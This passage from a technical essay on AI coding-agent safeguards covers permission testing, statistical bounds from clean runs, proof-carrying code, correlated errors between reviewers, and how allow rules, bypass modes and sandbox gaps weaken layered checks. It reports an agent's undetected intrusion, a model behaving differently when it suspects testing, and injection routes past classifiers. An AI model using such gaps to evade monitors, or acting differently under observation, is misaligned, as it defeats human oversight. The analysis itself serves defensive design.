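4. Aletheia runs the same tests on every result. If the renamed function works in both the full sandbox and a restricted one, the task did not need the missing permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

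Whoever writes the tests must write them independently of the instruction file. Otherwise, an attacker who can edit that file could make the upload a requirement for passing.

Permissions can also overlap. Removing the right to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder. Let *A*(*C*) be the set of operations that the full sandbox allows, and *A*(*C*<sup>−*p*</sup>) the set that remains without permission *p*. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary only if both results pass the tests and

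*A*(*C*<sup>−*p*</sup>) ⊊ *A*(*C*),

which means that the restricted sandbox allows strictly less.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 on average. These results are good, but every file was tested on the same small renaming task, which needs little more than permission to edit one file, so almost any request for more access was unnecessary. A much cruder check that flagged every such request might have caught as many attacks, but the evaluation did not include one. It also used only one model.

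The three false alarms show that whether a permission is needed depends on the task. A permission that is useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing the project, so Shi, Chen and colleagues recommend testing each file on tasks that cover its intended use. They also warn against removing every flagged permission at once, because an agent with two editing tools can do without either one but not both.

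Aletheia can justify removing a permission but gives only weak support for adding one, which is its main limitation for someone deciding whether to grant access. A successful run without a permission shows that the task doesn't need it, but a failed run may only mean that the agent chose a bad plan or used up its eight turns. Aletheia also has to run the task repeatedly, which is harder when the task changes a live database than when it edits a copy of a project.

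### What a clean record shows

Suppose a program has run *n* times without doing harm. If each run independently has the same probability *p* of doing harm, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

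| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The true rate of harm may well be zero after 300 clean runs, but that many runs is not enough to rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, an agent running 200 commands a day would do harm twice a day on average. A plan to promote a skill after "several" reliable uses looks weak, since ten clean uses are compatible with harm in a quarter of runs. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

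Engineers faced this problem in aircraft control software long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If a system just met this standard, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

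Repairing faults during testing does not shorten the wait enough, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it lowers the failure rate by less. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

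Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They started from an observer with no prior knowledge of how reliable a program is. If the program has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, the observer's probability that it will survive a further time *t* is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

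After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. An observer who already had strong reasons to trust the program could justify more confidence, but the test would then add little. Someone who claims a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have expected close to a million before the test began.

Coding agents do not have to meet aircraft standards, and a few thousand runs in a container cost little. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject 18 years later. They agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, and denied having set a numerical limit for all software. But they wrote that as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up recognises a failure when one happens. This is a difficulty with agents. For example, Anthropic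 did not discover its model's January 2026 intrusion until August, so the run would have counted as clean until then.

### Whose record it is

The rule of three assumes that the code stays the same, runs under the same conditions, and behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. All three assumptions are less reliable with agents.

Most of an agent's programs are new, so they have no track record. A system could assign trust to the program, the agent or the type of task, and each choice has a drawback.

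A record for one program is the easiest to interpret. If the harness saves a script and runs it unchanged every night, 300 clean nights count as 300 runs. Once the agent edits the script, the count should start again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. An allow rule that names a script without checking its contents would extend trust in the old version to the new one.

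When a track record is kept for the agent, each new script counts as one more sample of its work. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a similar case with human developers, where a development method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes out of ten the chance of failure is still one in twelve. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. A new model version or a change to the agent's standing instructions raises the same doubt about the agent's record.

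Keeping a separate record for each type of task makes the runs in each record more alike but leaves fewer of them. If 300 clean runs are split equally among ten types of task, each type has only 30, and its bound is about 10%, compared with 1% for all 300 together. Pooling the runs gives a tighter bound but could hide one dangerous type among nine safe ones.

The evidence must also come from matching conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Granting a privilege changes the setting. The record of an agent that could only read files doesn't show what it would do if it could delete them. Any attempts to delete files that the sandbox blocked and logged are better evidence.

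Attacks make the calculation even less reliable because they do not happen at random. If none of the 300 runs contained a prompt injection, the record does not show how the agent responds to one. An attacker who finds an injection that works can also use it every time.

The audit results that cheema discussed suggest that Mythos 5.2 often acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. Extra test runs cannot show whether an agent would behave the same way outside a test, because the rule of three allows only for chance. The agent's real work can be monitored too, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

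### Code that carries its own proof

A proof covers every run of the code, including runs under conditions nobody has tested. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a computer could use such a proof to accept code from an untrusted source, a method they called proof-carrying code.

Their main example was the packet filter, a small program that decides which network packets an application receives. It works fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty or malicious filter could overwrite anything. Kernels usually guarded against this by interpreting the filter in a restricted language or by adding a check before each access to memory, both of which slow it down. Proof-carrying code replaces those checks with a procedure that happens once:

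1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. For a packet filter, the policy might allow reading the packet and using a small scratch area, but no other memory. It also lists what the filter can take for granted, such as the packet's minimum length.
2. The filter's author turns the program into a logical formula, working backwards from the last instruction. Each memory access adds a condition that the address must be one the policy allows.
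3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The kernel checks that the proof is valid and that it belongs to this program and this policy.
5. If so, the kernel runs the filter at full speed without any further safety checks.

Suppose the kernel guarantees that every packet is at least 64 bytes long, and the filter contains these lines:

```
i = packet[12]
if i >= length: reject
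value = packet[i]
```

The first line is safe because byte 12 is always inside a packet of 64 bytes or more. The third line reads from a position that depends on the packet's contents, which nobody knows in advance. But the second line ensures that the program reaches the third only if *i* is less than the packet's length, so the formula needs to hold only in that case and is easy to prove. Without the second line, the formula would require every possible *i* to lie inside the packet. This is false, so no valid proof would exist and the kernel would refuse the filter.

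The kernel does not have to trust the author, the compiler or the software that found the proof. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way to the kernel, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the policy. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by other methods.

Rice's theorem still applies, but the difficulty now falls on the program's author, who may be unable to find a proof even when the program is safe. Necula and Lee called generating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. They generated theirs automatically, but the filters contained no loops. A program with loops also needs statements of what stays true on each pass.

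The checker also has to be right. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after a static analyser has examined them, but the analyser rejects some safe programs because it analyses each value separately. For example, a program may write some number of bytes into an 800-byte space, then write only into the space that remains. The analyser calculates a maximum of 800 bytes for each write, adds the two, and rejects the program because the total might be 1,600. Recent research systems let the user supply a proof in such cases, which the kernel checks.

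In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) report 13 bugs in the checker of one such system and show that a forged proof could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. Some steps in a proof went unchecked, so the kernel accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The new checker rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast. It still depends on several parts outside the proof, including the C compiler and the analyser that works out what needs proving.

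### Proofs for AI-written code and policies

Language models have made the 1996 obstacle much smaller. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, which pairs a general coding agent with a proof checker. Aria proved every statement it attempted in four collections of proofs about software and other subjects, without help from human experts. Its harness rejects proofs that leave a gap or omit a statement. In principle, an agent could write a script together with its proof, and the harness would need to trust only the checker.

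Writing a new proof for every script still takes time, as Hu and colleagues objected. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) avoids this by proving a property of the harness instead. Every value in its programming language carries a label, which the harness uses to control where information can flow. A machine-checked theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code. The theorem guarantees only information flow control, and only for programs in that language.

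*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the policy that controls an agent's actions. It starts with a security request in ordinary language, which one model turns into a policy, written as a short Python function, and a list of formal constraints. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and tests the function. A verifier then tries to prove that if the stated preconditions hold when the function starts, the stated postconditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the constraints, and the verifier tries again. While the agent works, another model extracts the relevant details from each proposed action, and the function uses them to allow or refuse the action.

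On a set of attacks against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard cut the average success rate from 51.9% to zero. When the parts of the system were added one at a time, the rate reached zero before the verifier was added, so the proof was not responsible for that result. A language model that judged the actions without any code or proof also stopped every attack.

VeriGuard's advantage over the model judge was in ordinary work, where agents finished 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the judge. VeriGuard reached 63.3% by stopping only the offending tool call and asking the agent for a new plan. When it blocked the agent's whole action instead, agents finished 38.1% of their tasks. The proof still has value because it covers cases that a set of attacks leaves out, but the experiment does not measure that benefit.

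### Whether the proof covers the right property

A proof establishes only the stated property. A packet filter can access only its own memory and still discard the wrong packets. A clean-up script could have a valid proof that it deletes files only in one folder and still delete the only copy of the user's results from that folder.

A language model generates VeriGuard's constraints, so Miculicich and colleagues say that the verification is sound only if users check that the constraints match their intent. When no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading. On a test of rules for web browsing, the rules allowed 5% to 9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked. Either the verified policy was wrong or the model had passed it the wrong details, and the proof rules out neither error. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system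 that translates agents' instructions and written company policies into verified rules, so it also depends on an accurate translation.

A proof of the right property can also rely on a wrong description of the computer. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, not to the system itself. In the September deletion, a proof that the agent's clean-up stayed inside the test environment could have been valid if the description treated every folder as a real folder, but the junctions would still have led the clean-up into the live project.

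The frequency of such errors is hard to estimate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini was still asking how regulators should interpret expensive safety analyses that so often turn out to be wrong.

The agent should not be the only one to choose which property to prove, because it could choose one that is easy to prove but does not cover the danger. Users can probably check a simple property themselves, such as "writes only in this folder and never uses the network", but a sandbox can enforce that without a proof. A proof is more useful for properties that a sandbox cannot enforce, such as that a converted database still contains every record of the original. These properties are harder to state correctly,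 and a user who cannot read the formal version has to rely on someone else's translation.

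## How one layer can weaken another

Tests, clean records and proofs can all be misleading, so most published systems use several safeguards at once. A second safeguard adds protection only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. It can also make a system less safe if approval by one safeguard switches off another, or if the safeguards are so strict that users turn them off.

### What a second check adds

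As an invented example, suppose one check misses 10% of dangerous actions, another misses 7%, and an action runs only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 7% of the 10% that got past the first, so the pair misses 0.7%. If their errors coincide, so that the first check misses everything the second misses, the pair misses 7%, the same as the second check alone.

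Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that follows from the definition of correlation. If the checks have miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share missed by both = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)).

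With the invented rates, 10,000 dangerous actions would give these results:

| How the two checks' errors relate | Dangerous actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| They never overlap | 0 |
| Independent | 70 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 300 |
| They coincide as far as possible | 700 |

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a person and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. The correlation between their errors is weak, at about 0.09. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped little, mainly because the testers missed so many commands on their own.

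### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

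Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, which ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of the tests.

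But 1,255 of the tests caused more than one program to fail, about ten times the 126 or so expected from the programs' individual failure rates if errors were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification for the shared faults.

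The experiment covered one small problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected.

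Using a different agent did not guarantee different errors. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed some tests, and in 87 of those pairs they failed exactly the same tests. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three programs reduced average failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The vote removes a fault that only one program has, but not one that two share.

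### Choosing checks with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these lessons to security. Their main example is intrusion detection, in which software monitors a system for attacks. For an attack *x*, let θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the probability that detector A misses it and θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*) the probability that detector B does. If *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the averages of these over all the attacks that occur, then

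share missed by both = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*).

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. This can happen even when the detectors run on separate machines and err independently on any particular attack, because some attacks are harder for both to detect.

Suppose 80% of attacks are ordinary and 20% are disguised. Suppose also that detectors B and C have the same average miss rate, but only B shares A's weakness.

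| Detector | Ordinary attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 31% | 7% |
| C | 8.5% | 1% | 7% |
| A and B together | 0.02% | 13% | 2.6% |
| A and C together | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0.2% |

Together, A and B miss about twelve times as many attacks as A and C. Someone who bought the two detectors with the best averages could end up with a poor pair. The averages also hold only if the mix of attacks stays the same, and attackers control that mix. If they used only disguised attacks, A and B together would miss 13% of them. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini want tests to report results separately for each type of attack.

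They distinguish three ways of making redundant parts fail differently: designers can separate the parts so that a common cause is less likely to affect both, require the parts to use different methods, or tailor each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. Separation can at best make failures independent, while the other two can in theory make joint failures rarer than independence would, as with A and C. A static check and a sandbox are a promising pair by this standard because they rely on different facts. But each added layer brings its own false alarms and overhead.

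### When one model reviews another

An agent and its reviewer are harder to keep separate. In March 2026, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as those it reviewed. OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it used GPT-5.4 in April, as Trębacz and colleagues report.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

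Choosing a reviewer from another model family may help less than these findings suggest. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, that share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

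With the invented miss rates of 10% and 7%, the formula shows that reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share missed by both from 3.5% to 2.7%. But if the reviewer from another family missed 11% instead of 7%, the share would return to 3.5%. A reviewer's accuracy therefore deserves at least as much attention as its family. However, Gorbett and colleagues tested factual claims, not dangerous commands, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

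The most useful figure for a reviewer is its miss rate on the mistakes made by the agent it reviews. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on overeager actions approximates this, because those actions came from real Claude sessions.

Anthropic tries to keep the layers from making the same errors by withholding tool results from the classifier. Text injected into those results therefore has to get past a scanner and then mislead the agent into proposing an action the classifier will still allow. Anthropic considers this much harder than getting past either layer alone.

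The two models still both receive the user's messages. If a user vaguely asks an agent to "clean up" some work, both models can read the same permission into it. A malicious prompt that an employee was tricked into pasting, as in Anthropic's February exercise, would also reach both.

Anthropic considers monitoring the agent's written reasoning a better complement to the classifier, which does not receive that reasoning. The classifier may still block an action when the model's reasoning hides bad intentions, and monitoring the reasoning may reveal bad intentions when the action looks harmless.

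### When an approval removes a layer

In the setups described so far, an action must pass every check, but in some products one approval is enough. According to OpenAI, if an allow rule in Codex matches a command, the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A rule that is broader than the user realised therefore lets every command it matches skip both the reviewer and the sandbox.

This changes the arithmetic. Suppose that rules wrongly allow 10% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer wrongly approves 7% of the rest. The system then misses

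10% + (90% × 7%) = 16.3%,

which is more than either check would miss alone.

OpenAI offers these rules because a task sometimes needs a specific exception, and letting one command run outside the sandbox is often better than giving every command more access. But Codex can also propose a rule when it requests permission to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI advises users to review the proposed rule carefully, since a user who accepts it in a hurry could mistakenly grant a standing approval instead of a single one.

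Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, describes a Claude Code mode in which commands inside the sandbox need no approval, so the sandbox replaces the reviewer. Users can also list commands that always run outside it. By default, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, though users can change a setting to make it stop instead. This default lets people keep working, but it conflicts with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

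Some exceptions preserve more of the sandbox's protection than others. If a tool needs to write to a folder outside the project, Anthropic recommends allowing writes to that folder in the sandbox instead of running the tool outside it. The sandbox's other limits then still apply to the tool, although every other command can write to the folder too. Maloyan's Commit Boundary pattern avoids the problem because an approved program still runs in its container.

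### What a reviewer at the boundary never sees

Approvals can also leave whole types of action unchecked. According to OpenAI, Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. The sandbox alone governs actions inside the boundary, while the reviewer decides whether an action can cross it, because an approved action no longer has to stay within the sandbox's limits. Multiplying their miss rates would therefore be wrong even if their errors were independent. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the sandbox permits 30 of every 100 dangerous actions and the reviewer misses 10% of the other 70. The system misses 30 + 7 = 37 of the 100, and a perfect reviewer would lower this only to 30.

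Harmful actions that need only ordinary access are the most likely to escape notice. For example, an agent might overwrite the wrong file in the workspace or add harmful code that someone later runs elsewhere. Auto mode leaves a smaller gap of the same kind because it exempts edits inside the project.

A sandbox also leaves some of an agent's actions uncovered. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's built-in file-editing tools, which rely on permission rules, or its control of the user's screen. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the sandbox and auto mode work independently and can be combined, but auto mode does not require a sandbox. A company that turns on one should therefore not assume it has both.

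### Safeguards that users switch off

Strict safeguards interrupt people, who then look for ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that "approval friction harms security". Anthropic's August 2026 announcement shows how common the workarounds had become by June:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
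- 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which skips almost all permission prompts.

Many of the allow rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a program to do the same things. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had created a rule, so the share of all users with a rule this broad could be almost half or about a quarter.

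The figures do not show why people did this, and not all of it was reckless. Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, and some of those sessions may have run there. The others had little protection left because, as Anthropic notes, the isolation boundary is what protects the system when there are no prompts to catch mistakes.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to launch a copy of itself without protections. OpenAI warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that Auto-review is meant to guard.

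A stricter check can therefore protect less than a looser one. Suppose a strict check misses 1% of dangerous actions, but users bypass it in 25% of sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, 25.75% of those actions get through. A looser check that misses 10% and that users bypass in 5% of sessions lets through 14.5%. Apart from the 25%, these numbers are invented, and nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for a real product.

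Anthropic suspends the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Claude Code does not change the user's settings, so the broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

This removes one way around the reviewer without asking users to rewrite their rules, but it depends on recognising which rules are too broad. Anthropic calls its list a best effort and expects any such list to be incomplete. Users can still switch to bypass mode, so the measure works only if auto mode interrupts them rarely enough that they don't. OpenAI relies more on advising users to write narrow rules.

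### Fixed rules or model judgement

Designers disagree about how far to trust a model's judgement. Some want deterministic enforcement, in which the same action under the same policy always gets the same decision. Others accept a model's occasional mistakes because it can take into account circumstances that no rule covers.

The best argument for deterministic enforcement is that its decisions don't depend on how a request is worded. A model may approve a request it had refused once the agent rewords it, but a kernel rule against writing to a folder will block every attempt. Engineers can also test such a rule thoroughly, and sometimes prove that it works. In Li's experiment, ShellPlan stopped every attack, but a model that judged each command did not. OpenAI argues that a sandbox lets users rely on enforced limits instead of the agent's intentions.

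Supporters of model judgement reply that a fixed rule cannot take into account what the user wants. A deletion the user asked for in one session may be a disaster in another. A model can also consider together steps that a simple rule would treat separately. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what the program would do, whereas an allow rule for Python checks only how the command begins. Users also have less reason to turn the protection off if a model can approve unusual but reasonable requests.

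Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as a compromise that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". They hope that agents will eventually earn the same permissions as employees, but say that agents have not earned them yet.

The choice between deterministic enforcement and a model's judgement depends partly on whether someone can describe the harm in advance. "Never write outside this folder" is easy to state and enforce, so a model's judgement adds little and could introduce errors. But nobody can write a complete rule for deleting only the branches the user meant. Deterministic enforcement also needs a suitable policy, which the researchers in the Brown experiment assumed was available for every request.

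Most current products use both rules and classifiers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's deny rules apply before its classifier does. They apply even in bypass mode, when the user has switched off everything else. Anthropic also has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier must never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These can still fail, because the classifier has to recognise that an action belongs to a forbidden category.

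A system that combines fixed limits with case-by-case review can let either one override the other. In Codex, a reviewer's approval can lift the sandbox's limits for one action, so those limits are only as reliable as the reviewer's judgment. In Claude Code, the classifier cannot override a deny rule, so a legitimate action that the rule blocks stays blocked until a person changes the rule.
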